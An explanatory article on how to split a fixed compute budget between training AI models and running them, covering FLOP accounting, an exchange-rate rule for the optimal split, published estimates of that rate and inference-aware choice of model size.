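# How to split a fixed compute budget between training AI and running it

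## What training and running each buy

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Training uses computing power ("compute") to find good values for the weights. Running the model, also called inference, takes compute too, because the computer has to apply the finished weights to each task, such as answering a question or writing a program. The same chips can do either job, so anyone with a limited supply has to divide them between training a better model and running the one they have. The usual unit of compute for both is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

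Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token. The training program compares these with the actual next token to calculate an error, called the "loss". It then works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference does only the prediction step and leaves the weights unchanged.

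### Why a training token costs three times as much

The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so training takes about $6N$ FLOP per token.

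The factor of two has a simple origin, and *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth observation data, sets it out for a single layer. The backward pass has to find two things: how the loss changes with the layer's inputs, so that the error signal can travel to the layer below, and how it changes with the layer's weights, so that the program can update them. Each calculation is about as large as the forward pass, at 2 FLOP per parameter. Hence 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. With $D$ training tokens and $D_{\rm inf}$ tokens of later use,

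$$T \approx 6ND, \qquad I \approx 2ND_{\rm inf},$$

where $T$ is training compute and $I$ is inference compute.

In these rules, $N$ should count only the parameters that act on a given token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made this correction for T5, an older model in which half the parameters are active at a time. The rules also leave out most of the compute used by attention, the step in which each token looks back at earlier ones. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention adds a fraction of roughly $n/12d$ to the compute of the forward pass, where $n$ is the length of the text in view and $d$ is the width of the network. For a width of 10,000, that is under 1% at 1,000 tokens of context but about 107% at 128,000 (own arithmetic). The rules were therefore very good approximations for the models of 2020, but they can underestimate compute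 by a factor of two for AI agents that work through long documents.

### Paying once and paying every time

Once a developer has a model's weights, it can copy them at almost no cost and run them in any number of data centres at once. Economists call such a good non-rival, because one use takes nothing away from another. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the world economy by the research organisation Epoch AI, accordingly treats training as a fixed cost, like research, and inference as a recurring one, since each use needs fresh compute.

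This is why companies can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person. According to Epoch AI, developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of graphics processors, while a running instance needs a few dozen. A per-use cost has no such economy of scale, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly over time.

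In practice, the line between training and running is less clear, because training can include inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference that serves outside users from inference that forms part of a training programme inside the lab. Reinforcement learning is an obvious example of the second kind. The model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and the program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. This can also involve forward passes through other networks, such as a reward model, which scores whole sequences, and a critic, which gives a value for every token (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). For dividing a budget, it seems best to classify operations by purpose and count any that help produce the weights towards $T$, whatever kind of pass they involve.

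### What inference buys: AI workers

Tokens are an awkward measure of useful work, and economic models mostly convert them into workers. An AI worker is enough running copies of a model to do one person's work on a given task. *GATE* calculates the number of these workers, which it calls "digital workers", by dividing the compute available for running AI on a task by the compute needed to match one human at it. The number depends on the task, so a model may supply a million workers for translation and none for running a laboratory.

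An example with round numbers gives a feel for the scale. It is own arithmetic and comes from no source. Take a budget of $10^{26}$ FLOP. It pays for one large training run: at about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, it would train a model of some 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Or it pays for running an existing model with $10^{11}$ active parameters:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{2 \times 10^{11}} = 5 \times 10^{14} \text{ tokens}.$$

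If an AI worker processes 100 tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year, it processes $7.2 \times 10^{8}$ tokens a year, and the budget is enough for about 700,000 worker-years.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* offers two checks on the figure of 100 tokens a second, which comes to 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day. The first uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, which gives 240,000 tokens a day. The second uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a full day. Over 250 working days, the same budget would provide about 8 million worker-years using the thinking-speed estimate and between 250,000 and 2.5 million using the METR estimate (own arithmetic again).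 The METR estimate looks like the better guide because it comes from tasks a model actually did, but it covers only software. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's whole inference fleet in 2025 was equivalent to 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) represents one pattern of agent work as 25,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written. If the 100 tokens a second are all written ones, and the model has to process everything it reads afresh, 700,000 worker-years shrink to about 27,000. The FLOP count is a ceiling in any case, because a model writes its tokens one after another and the chips must fetch the weights from memory for each step, which often leaves the arithmetic units idle. When Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 real inference runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their stated computing speed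 and 30% of their stated memory bandwidth. These problems don't invalidate the idea of an AI worker, but a headcount derived from FLOP alone could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

### What training buys: capability

The case for spending on training rests on scaling laws, empirical formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found smooth power laws, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). In their fit, ten times more compute, used efficiently, lowers the loss by about 11%. Small drops in loss can accompany large gains in task performance. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained 47 models and found that loss closely tracked average accuracy on tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. It is less certain that training compute will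 keep predicting capability this well. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* examines how extra compute when a model is run might weaken this connection.

Raw FLOP counts also leave out algorithmic progress, which lets a run in 2025 get more out of each operation than a run in 2020 did. Effective compute corrects for this. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines it as software quality multiplied by physical compute, so if 2025 algorithms need a tenth of the operations that 2020 algorithms needed, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten in 2020. *GATE* cites studies in which the compute needed for a fixed benchmark score halved every 9 to 16 months. Better software raises the effective compute of every chip already installed, whereas better hardware helps only with new purchases. However, this measure uses a single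 multiplier for all algorithmic progress, and a discovery that makes training twice as efficient may not make inference more efficient. *GATE* applies the same multiplier to both and acknowledges that real improvements may differ with the scale of computation.

Dividing compute is a real problem in large part because a bigger training run usually means a bigger model, which needs more compute for every token. The 900-billion-parameter model in the example above would need nine times as much compute per token as the 100-billion one, so $10^{26}$ FLOP would provide only about 76,000 worker-years of its work, unless it could do the same work in fewer tokens. Developers can avoid part of this increase by training a smaller model for longer.

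### A stock and a flow

Training compute accumulates. The weights that a company produced in March are still there in September, whereas an idle chip-hour in March is gone. *GATE* writes this as

$$\dot{C}_T(t) = D(t),$$

where $C_T$ is the size of the largest training run so far and $D(t)$ here stands for the compute going into training at time $t$. Strictly, two separate runs do not add up to one run of double the size. *GATE* defends the simplification on the grounds that budgets grow exponentially, so the latest additions dominate the total anyway, and that developers increasingly update their models in many stages.

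Inference uses compute for as long as the model is being served, so a fixed budget needs a stated period. If a company's chips deliver $10^{25}$ FLOP a day, and it trains a model for ten days and then only serves it, its training share is 50% over the first 20 days, 10% over 100 days, and under 3% over a year (own arithmetic). The company's choice is the same in all three cases. Anyone who compares two published training shares without checking the periods is therefore likely to mistake a difference in periods for a disagreement about how to split compute.

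### Three decisions that share a name

Writers use "the trade-off between training and inference" for at least three different choices.

A developer about to train a model has to pick its size. Sardana and colleagues hold the model's quality and its expected lifetime demand, $D_{\rm inf}$, fixed, and look for the number of parameters, $N$, and training tokens, $D$, that minimise total compute, $6ND + 2ND_{\rm inf}$. The total is an output of this calculation rather than a fixed budget, and the developer needs to forecast demand before training starts.

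An AI company has to divide its chips between training models and running them. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues for a roughly equal split. In practice, companies also use compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* uses "training compute" to mean only the compute for a model's final training run, and notes that GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

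Economists who simulate AI's effect on the world have to divide a whole economy's compute between training AI and running it, year after year. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner chooses the division that gives people the most consumption over time, counting later consumption for less. At each moment, the compute used for training and for running AI on every automated task cannot exceed the world's supply. That supply grows with investment, so the division chosen now affects how much compute is available later.

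Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) write in *Trading off compute in training and inference* that inference over a model's lifetime often takes far more compute than its training did. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference. Both can be true because the first compares one model's training with all the inference that model ever does for its users, while the second compares a year of OpenAI's experiments and training runs with a year of serving.

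### Why the split matters for takeoff

"Takeoff" is the transition from AI with a limited economic role to AI that could replace human cognitive work altogether. Davidson measures it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. In his account, AI can perform a task once some model is good enough, but automating the task also requires enough running copies to replace everyone who does that work. Training compute mainly determines whether the model is good enough, and inference compute determines how many copies can run.

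A society that used all its chips for training would have a very capable model but no capacity to run it, while one that stopped training could run vast numbers of copies, all limited to the same tasks. The two kinds of compute can partly replace each other, because a weaker model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer can sometimes match a stronger one. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that a given technique saves about one order of magnitude (OOM) of either kind in exchange for somewhat more than one OOM of the other. Combining techniques usually saves at most two or three OOMs, and beyond that a larger training run is necessary.

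## Finding the split that gives the most output

The best split between training and inference compute depends almost entirely on the rate at which one can replace the other. This exchange rate, $c$, is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of inference compute saved by one more OOM of training compute, with output held constant. If $c = 1$, a model trained with ten times the compute can do the same work with a tenth of the inference compute. If $c = 0.5$, it needs about a third.

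### From an exchange rate to a split

Epoch AI gets from the exchange rate to a formula for output with two assumptions. One is that output rises in proportion to inference compute while the model stays the same, since twice as many copies do twice as much work. Output is then $f(T, I) = g(T) \cdot I$, where $g(T)$ is what a unit of inference compute achieves with a model of training compute $T$. The other is that the exchange rate is the same everywhere, so that dividing training compute by any factor $x$ and multiplying inference compute by $x^c$ leaves output unchanged:

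$$f(T, I) = f(T/x,\; I \cdot x^c).$$

Because $x$ can be any number, it can be $T$ itself. Training compute then falls to 1, and $f(T, I) = f(1, I \cdot T^c) = g(1) \cdot I \cdot T^c$. Since $g(1)$ is a constant,

$$\text{output} \propto I \times T^c.$$

Now suppose the whole budget is $C$ and a fraction $q$, the training share, goes to training. Then $T = qC$, $I = (1-q)C$, and output is proportional to $C^{1+c}\, q^c (1-q)$. Adding 1% to training compute raises output by about $c$% and uses up $q$% of the budget. Adding 1% to inference compute raises output by 1% and uses up $(1-q)$% of the budget. At the best split both have to give the same gain per FLOP, because otherwise moving some compute from one to the other would raise output. So

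$$\frac{c}{q} = \frac{1}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Training gets half the budget at $c = 1$, two thirds at $c = 2$, and one third at $c = 0.5$. The ratio of training to inference compute is $c$, which doesn't depend on the size of the budget. Under these assumptions, a company with a thousand chips should split them the same way as a company with a million, although the larger company gets more output per chip.

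Ege Erdil derived the same rule in his analysis for Epoch AI by holding performance fixed and minimizing total compute. Suppose that cutting training compute by $\beta$ OOMs requires raising inference compute by $\alpha$ OOMs to keep performance the same. Starting from a pair $(T, I)$, every pair $(10^{-\beta t}\,T,\; 10^{\alpha t}\,I)$ then performs equally well. If the starting pair uses the least total compute, the derivative of the total with respect to $t$ must be zero at $t = 0$, which requires $\alpha I = \beta T$. Training therefore takes $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of the total. Since $c = \alpha/\beta$, dividing top and bottom by $\beta$ gives $c/(1+c)$ again. The two problems have the same answer because any split that uses more compute than necessary for a given output could also have produced more output from the same budget.

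In Erdil's simplest example, $c = 1$ and a lab uses 1 zettaFLOP ($10^{21}$ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference. If it uses ten times as much for training, it can cut inference to a tenth, so 10 + 10 = 20 zettaFLOP achieve the same result as the original 101. No other split uses less compute, because the product of training compute $T$ and inference compute $I$ has to stay at 100, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal.

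He also works through a case with $c = 2$ and a budget of 300 zettaFLOP, where an equal split is a mistake. Raising training compute by 0.1 OOM, from 150 to 189, allows 0.2 OOM less inference compute, from 150 to 95, so the same performance takes about 283 zettaFLOP in total. From a split of 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same step would raise the total to 315, and the opposite step would raise it too. If the lab uses all 300 zettaFLOP, the 200/100 split gives about 19% more output than an equal split (own arithmetic).

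### What a wrong split costs

Small errors in the split lose little output, but large ones lose a lot. The figures here are our own calculations. When $c = 1$, a developer that spends a share $q$ of its compute on training gets output proportional to $q(1-q)$. This reaches its maximum of $1/4$ at $q = 1/2$, so the developer gets a fraction $4q(1-q)$ of the best possible output. Output also grows with the square of the budget, so the loss can be expressed as wasted chips.

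| Training share | Output, compared with the best split | Budget that would give the same output with an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 96% | 98% |
| 70% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 64% | 80% |
| 90% | 36% | 60% |
| 99% | 4% | 20% |

At $c = 1$, a developer with a 90/10 split gets the same output as it would by switching off 40% of its chips and dividing the rest evenly. The loss is the same whether training or running the AI gets the larger share.

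In practice, a developer is more likely to choose the wrong split because it doesn't know $c$. If it splits compute evenly, it gets 92% of the best possible output when $c$ is 0.5, 95% when $c$ is 1.5 and 84% when $c$ is 2. At more extreme values, it gets about 65% when $c$ is 0.1 and just over 1% when $c$ is 10. Epoch AI points out that the best amounts of training and inference compute differ by more than a factor of ten only when $c$ is below 0.1 or above 10, and argues that the evidence doesn't support values anywhere near that far from 1. A rough estimate of $c$ is therefore good enough for most purposes if it has the right order of magnitude.

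### When extra copies add less

Doubling the number of AI copies may not double the work done, because copies can duplicate each other's efforts or have to wait for a step that only one of them can do. Epoch AI lists linear scaling among the unrealistic assumptions of its simple model of an AI economy.

To allow for this, let output be $T^a \times I^b$, with $b$ below 1 (own arithmetic again, from no source). The same gain-per-FLOP argument gives $a/q = b/(1-q)$, so

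$$q = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, doubling the number of copies raises output by only 41%, so it takes more copies to make up for a weaker model. The best training share therefore rises from a half to two thirds, which follows from the earlier rule with $c = a/b$.

However, diminishing returns justify a larger share for training only when they come from adding copies and a better model avoids them. A long mathematical proof may be like this, if one strong model gets further than ten weak ones working side by side. Training's best share doesn't change when the output itself has diminishing returns. Suppose people want only so much translation, so doubling the number of translated pages less than doubles their value. A better model that translates each page with fewer FLOP runs into that limit just as extra copies do. The value of the output is then $(I \times T^c)^b$, both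 exponents shrink by the same factor, and the best share stays at $c/(1+c)$.

### How to measure the exchange rate

The most detailed attempt to measure $c$ is still the 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson. They looked at five techniques that shift compute between training and use. For most of them, they traced curves of constant performance, which show the combinations of training and inference compute that reach the same score. A technique's "span" is the part of such a curve where saving 1% of either kind of compute requires less than 6% more of the other. At the ends of the span, where the exchange rate reaches 6 to 1, a developer would want a training share of either 14% or 86% (own arithmetic), so the span includes every case in which an even split is remotely sensible.

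| Technique | Largest span in training | Largest span in inference | Domain and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | Language; a published scaling law |
| Tree search | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM | The board game Hex; new experiments |
| Pruning | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM | Images; published results |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | Programming problems; published results, extrapolated |
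| Repeated sampling, costly checking | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | Programming problems; published results |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate | Too little data |

Overtraining means training a smaller model on more data than would minimize the training compute needed to reach a given loss. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that gives a language model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. For this row, Villalobos and Atkinson rewrote that formula in terms of training and inference compute, without training any new models.

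They ran their own experiments on tree search, extending earlier work by Andy Jones. A program like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, examines many possible continuations before it moves, and each position it examines requires a pass through the network. They varied both the size of the agents and the number of positions searched. Among weak players, a little more than 1.6 OOMs of extra search made up for 1 OOM less training. Among strong players, 1.1 OOMs of extra search made up for 1.6 OOMs less training, and near perfect play the trade-off disappeared.

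Pruning repeatedly removes the smallest weights from a trained network and retrains the rest. If each round removes 20% of the weights, shrinking the network to a tenth of its original size takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. That adds roughly 0.7 OOM of training to save 1 OOM of inference, a better rate than the other techniques offer. However, Villalobos and Atkinson suspect that this rate reflects overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples, and they don't expect the same rate from models that generate text.

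Repeated sampling means generating many answers and keeping a good one. The data came from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for competitive programming. When automatic tests can check every attempt, a weaker model can compensate by making many more attempts. When only ten attempts can be submitted, a filter has to choose them, and its mistakes limit how much further samples can help. The 6-OOM figure is the least certain in the table. It relies on extrapolating a fitted curve over twice the range of its data, and gains for Minerva, a mathematics model, levelled off even with unlimited tries.

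Dividing the inference compute saved by the training compute added, or the reverse, gives a rough $c$ for each technique (own arithmetic). It is about 0.6 for overtraining, 0.7 to 1.6 for tree search, 1.4 in the best case for pruning, and 1.45 to 2 for repeated sampling. These values correspond to putting between 37% and 67% of the compute budget into training.

Apart from pruning, the technique that spends training compute to save inference has the low figure, and the techniques that spend inference compute to save training have figures well above 1. This explains the "somewhat more than 1 OOM" in Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, which Epoch AI rounds to 1 in both directions for simplicity. Without that rounding, there is a range of good splits instead of a single one. Suppose that more training saves inference at a rate of only 0.6, while less training requires extra inference at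 a rate of 1.45. A developer then gains nothing by moving in either direction as long as $T/I$ is between 0.6 and 1.45, which means a training share between 37% and 59% (own arithmetic). An even split is in that range, but there isn't much reason to prefer it to 40/60 or 55/45.

Combining techniques can widen the range over which developers can trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. In Hex, overtraining and tree search together gave a range close to the sum of their separate ranges. Villalobos and Atkinson think this is a special case, because techniques that work in the same way limit each other. Overtraining and pruning, for example, both shrink the model, and a model can only shrink so far. The best setting of one technique can also depend on another. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found, using models of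 under a billion parameters, that a developer who plans to sample repeatedly should train a much smaller model for much longer.

### What reasoning models do to the estimate

The missing row in the table has since become important. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model", which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Users can now vary the length of that chain, and researchers can measure how much the extra tokens help.

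Fernando Ruiloba Portilla did this in August 2026 during a fellowship at MIRI. He grouped public test results by the model's training compute and the number of tokens it used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, one group of models used 111,300 tokens, and a group with about a tenth of the training compute used 1.6 million. He estimates that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, and notes that this agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson. But the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is only 1.2 orders of magnitude (own arithmetic).

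Both figures also count tokens, and a token from a larger model takes more compute. If developers split extra training compute evenly between parameters and data, in OOMs, then ten times the training brings 3.2 times the parameters, or 0.5 OOM more compute per token. Subtracting this leaves $c$ at 0.7 to 0.9 in FLOP. Parameter counts in recent models have often grown less than that. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. A correction of that size would put $c$ at 1.0 to 1.25. Together, these values of $c$ put the training share between 40% and 56% (all own arithmetic). This range comes from one test at one score and uses outside estimates of training compute for most of the closed models, so its agreement with the 2023 figures is reassuring but not strong confirmation.

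The estimates so far don't distinguish between types of training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord separates pre-training, where a model learns to predict text, from the reinforcement learning that follows, and finds very different exchange rates for the two. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, so $c$ is about 0.5.

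Later models fit this pattern reasonably well. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, close to the 3.2-fold reduction that an exponent of 0.5 gives. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other tests. Ord reads this as consistent with another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but he infers that increase from the pattern, so the comparison can't test the pattern.

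For pre-training, Ord uses a rate of about 1.5, treating 100 times the compute as equivalent to 1,000 times the inference. He takes this from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson. In his governance report, he equates ten times the inference with 3 to 10 times the pre-training, again citing Villalobos and Atkinson. Several of the published estimates therefore come from the same few experiments, done before reasoning models existed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

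Scaling up reinforcement learning gave a large return at first, despite its poor rate, because labs started from so little of it that total training compute barely rose. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute and cuts the tokens users need to a third. The exchange rate, measured against total training compute, is about 13. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the same saving in tokens gives a rate of only about 0.6 (own arithmetic). In November 2025 Ord thought that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far off. An estimate of $c$ based on a lab's experience in 2024 would therefore have been far too high within a couple of years.

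In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord applies the same logic to budgets, saying that each use of compute should get a share in proportion to how much doubling it improves capabilities. He guesses that the ratio might be 3:1:2 for pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference. This is the rule $a/(a+b)$ with a third input, and his exchange rates of 1.5, 0.5 and 1 are in the same ratio. Training, including reinforcement learning, would get two thirds of the compute (own arithmetic). He expects the 3 for pre-training to fall as high-quality text runs out.

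### How lasting is the inference burden?

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 to Ord's original blog post, *How Well Does RL Scale?*. On the slope for reinforcement learning, Epoch AI objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts and that Ord reads his slopes off a handful of points. Ord's November version of the paper includes a copy of the chart with the relative scale marked, which addresses the missing numbers but not the shortage of points.

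The more serious objection is that better algorithms change the slope. Epoch AI cites a study in which a newer method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller scale. If frontier labs have made a similar gain since o3, the exchange rate for reinforcement learning would now be about 1 instead of 0.5 (own arithmetic). OpenAI also had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of its training costs, so its early charts may well understate what is possible. Ord's 0.5 seems a fair reading of the first reasoning models but is probably too low for current ones.

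The disagreement is also about money. Ord argues that if a model needs 30 times as many tokens to reach its advertised performance, every use at that level costs 30 times as much. Using more tokens also means the same chips can run fewer AI workers. In Ord's governance report, a hundredfold increase in inference per task leaves enough compute to use the new model on only 1% as many tasks.

Epoch AI accepts this for a new model on the day of its release but doubts that the burden lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the dollar cost fell about threefold over eight months, equivalent to a little over fivefold a year (own arithmetic). Epoch AI estimates that overall, the cost of a fixed level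 of capability falls by 5 to 10 times a year. At the top of that range, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $500 two years later. Other estimates are much higher and less stable. Ruiloba Portilla finds a median fall of 73-fold a year in the cost of running one composite benchmark, but his weighted average is either 27-fold or 32,000-fold, depending on whether he includes a single outlying threshold.

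Epoch AI gives several reasons for caution about the trend it reports. Models below some size may never have strong general abilities, however well they are trained. Much of the saving comes from distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

The dispute matters less for dividing a budget than one might expect. If better software makes every FLOP of inference five times as productive, whatever model it runs, output becomes $5 \times I \times T^c$, and the 5 doesn't change which split gives the most output. Cheaper inference chips are similar. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. That is a gain of about 1.8 times per unit of compute, but it is no reason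 by itself to change the split if it helps all models equally. Distillation is different because it uses extra training to reduce the compute needed for inference. Savings from distillation are evidence that developers can still make this trade, and the compute for it has to come out of the training share.

Both sides could therefore be right about cost. A given capability gets cheaper quickly, as Epoch AI says, while users of the newest models keep paying the high prices Ord describes because they keep moving to harder tasks. The best split, however, would shift with a change in $c$ rather than in cost. The exchange leaves $c$ for reinforcement learning somewhere around 0.5 to 1, and nobody outside the labs can be more precise.

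### Where the rule stops working

The formula $I \times T^c$ can't hold for every split, because it implies that a developer can keep swapping one kind of compute for the other forever. Epoch AI points out that producing a new token must take at least about 1 FLOP, whereas under the formula the compute needed per token would fall without limit as training grew. But Erdil notes that the rule for the best split only requires the exchange rate to hold near the split a lab is considering.

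The rule gives the wrong answer when the range ends before the lab reaches the best split. Take the lab with 1 zettaFLOP for training and 100 for inference, and suppose the known techniques can move it by only half an OOM. It can raise training to 3.2 zettaFLOP and cut inference to 31.6, for a total of 34.8 instead of the 20 it would need at an even split. Training's share is then 9% (own arithmetic). The lab can't do better, even though the exchange rate was 1 throughout. Epoch AI considers this the most plausible way for its parity result to fail, with every method of saving inference already at its limit and inference still using most of the compute.

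The range can also end where training is too low for any amount of inference to make up for it. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every half-year of releases he examined. A job that needs a score above that level therefore requires a minimum amount of training compute. If $c = 1$ and a task needs a model that takes 70% of the budget to train, the best split is 70/30, and a developer who used the formula's 50/50 split would get no output (own arithmetic).

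Finally, $c$ differs between tasks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger of the two gpt-oss models improved about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model improved more per token. Ord expects extra inference to help most on tasks where people would need long, methodical reasoning and where a computer can check the answer. A developer can also direct inference to such tasks, using perhaps 1,000 times as much compute on a hard mathematics problem as on an easy question, whereas a larger pre-trained model needs more compute for every task.

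A company that serves many tasks with one model minimises total compute, with output on every task held fixed, when its ratio of training to inference compute equals a weighted average of the tasks' exchange rates. Each task's weight is its share of inference compute. With 80% of inference on tasks where $c = 0.6$ and 20% on tasks where $c = 2$, the average is 0.88 and training gets 47% of total compute (own arithmetic). The weights depend on what customers ask for, so two labs with identical technology could have good reasons to split their compute differently.

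## Choosing a model's size when heavy use is expected

The exchange-rate rule treats training compute as a single quantity, but a developer also has to choose how to divide it between parameters and data. An overtrained small model can perform as well as a larger one and takes less compute to run, so the best size depends on how much people will use the model.

### The best size if nobody uses the model

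Chinchilla scaling, the standard advice on model size, gives the number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$ that reach the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. It does not account for the compute used to run the model after training.

Earlier advice favoured larger models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow in proportion to $C^{0.73}$ and data only to $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is training compute. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text (own arithmetic). Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They predicted that the compute DeepMind had used for an earlier model, Gopher, would have produced a better model if it had gone into one a quarter of the size, trained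 on four times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher and other larger models. The rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter comes from Chinchilla.

They also fitted the formula for the loss that Villalobos and Atkinson later used:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

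$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. The constants come from fitting the formula to more than 400 training runs.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original charts and found that the published constants were biased because the fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding had biased them further. The stated confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments. With these errors fixed, the formula agrees with the two other methods in the original paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds that the basic advice still holds. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that may be better, with mostly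 lower errors when it predicts larger models or longer runs than those used to fit it.

The bias matters for the examples below, because Sardana and colleagues use constants close to the published ones. In their calculations, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trains on 4.26 trillion tokens. That is 61 tokens per parameter (own arithmetic), compared with 20 under the rule of thumb, so their starting point already uses a fairly large amount of data for the model's size.

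### Adding the cost of use

Sardana and colleagues fix the loss and the expected use, and minimise lifetime compute, $6ND + 2ND_{\rm inf}$, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues, in the Chinchilla work, fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Fixing the loss seems closer to how companies work, since a company usually needs a model to reach a certain quality before selling it. The developer can describe the target loss as that of a Chinchilla model of some size, such as 13 billion parameters. The expected use, $D_{\rm inf}$, counts both input and output tokens.

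The best pair of $N$ and $D$ has to satisfy a fairly simple condition, which the following argument derives (own arithmetic, though it also follows from rearranging an equation in their proof). Adding 1% to the number of parameters lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\alpha A N^{-\alpha}$. It also raises the whole bill by 1%, because both training and inference use every parameter. Adding 1% to the training data lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\beta B D^{-\beta}$ but raises only the training bill. As with the split between training and inference, the best choice is where both give the same gain per FLOP. So

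$$\frac{\alpha A N^{-\alpha}}{\beta B D^{-\beta}} = \frac{T + I}{T} = 1 + R, \qquad R = \frac{I}{T} = \frac{D_{\rm inf}}{3D}.$$

If nobody uses the model, $R = 0$ and the condition is the same as Chinchilla's. If inference takes as much compute as training, $R = 1$, and an extra 1% of parameters has to reduce the loss twice as much as an extra 1% of data to justify the compute it adds. That happens only when the model has fewer parameters and more training data than Chinchilla scaling recommends.

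The condition doesn't give $N$ directly, because $R$ depends on $D$, which the developer is still choosing. Sardana and colleagues prove that no general formula solves the problem, so they solve it numerically.

### Why the first reduction in size is almost free

A Chinchilla model is the size that takes the least training compute to reach a given quality. Training compute changes little near this minimum, so a slightly smaller model of the same quality takes only slightly more compute to train, while its inference compute falls in proportion to its size. With the constants that Sardana and colleagues use, a model 10% smaller than Chinchilla's takes about 0.4% more training compute, and one 20% smaller takes 1.7% more (own arithmetic).

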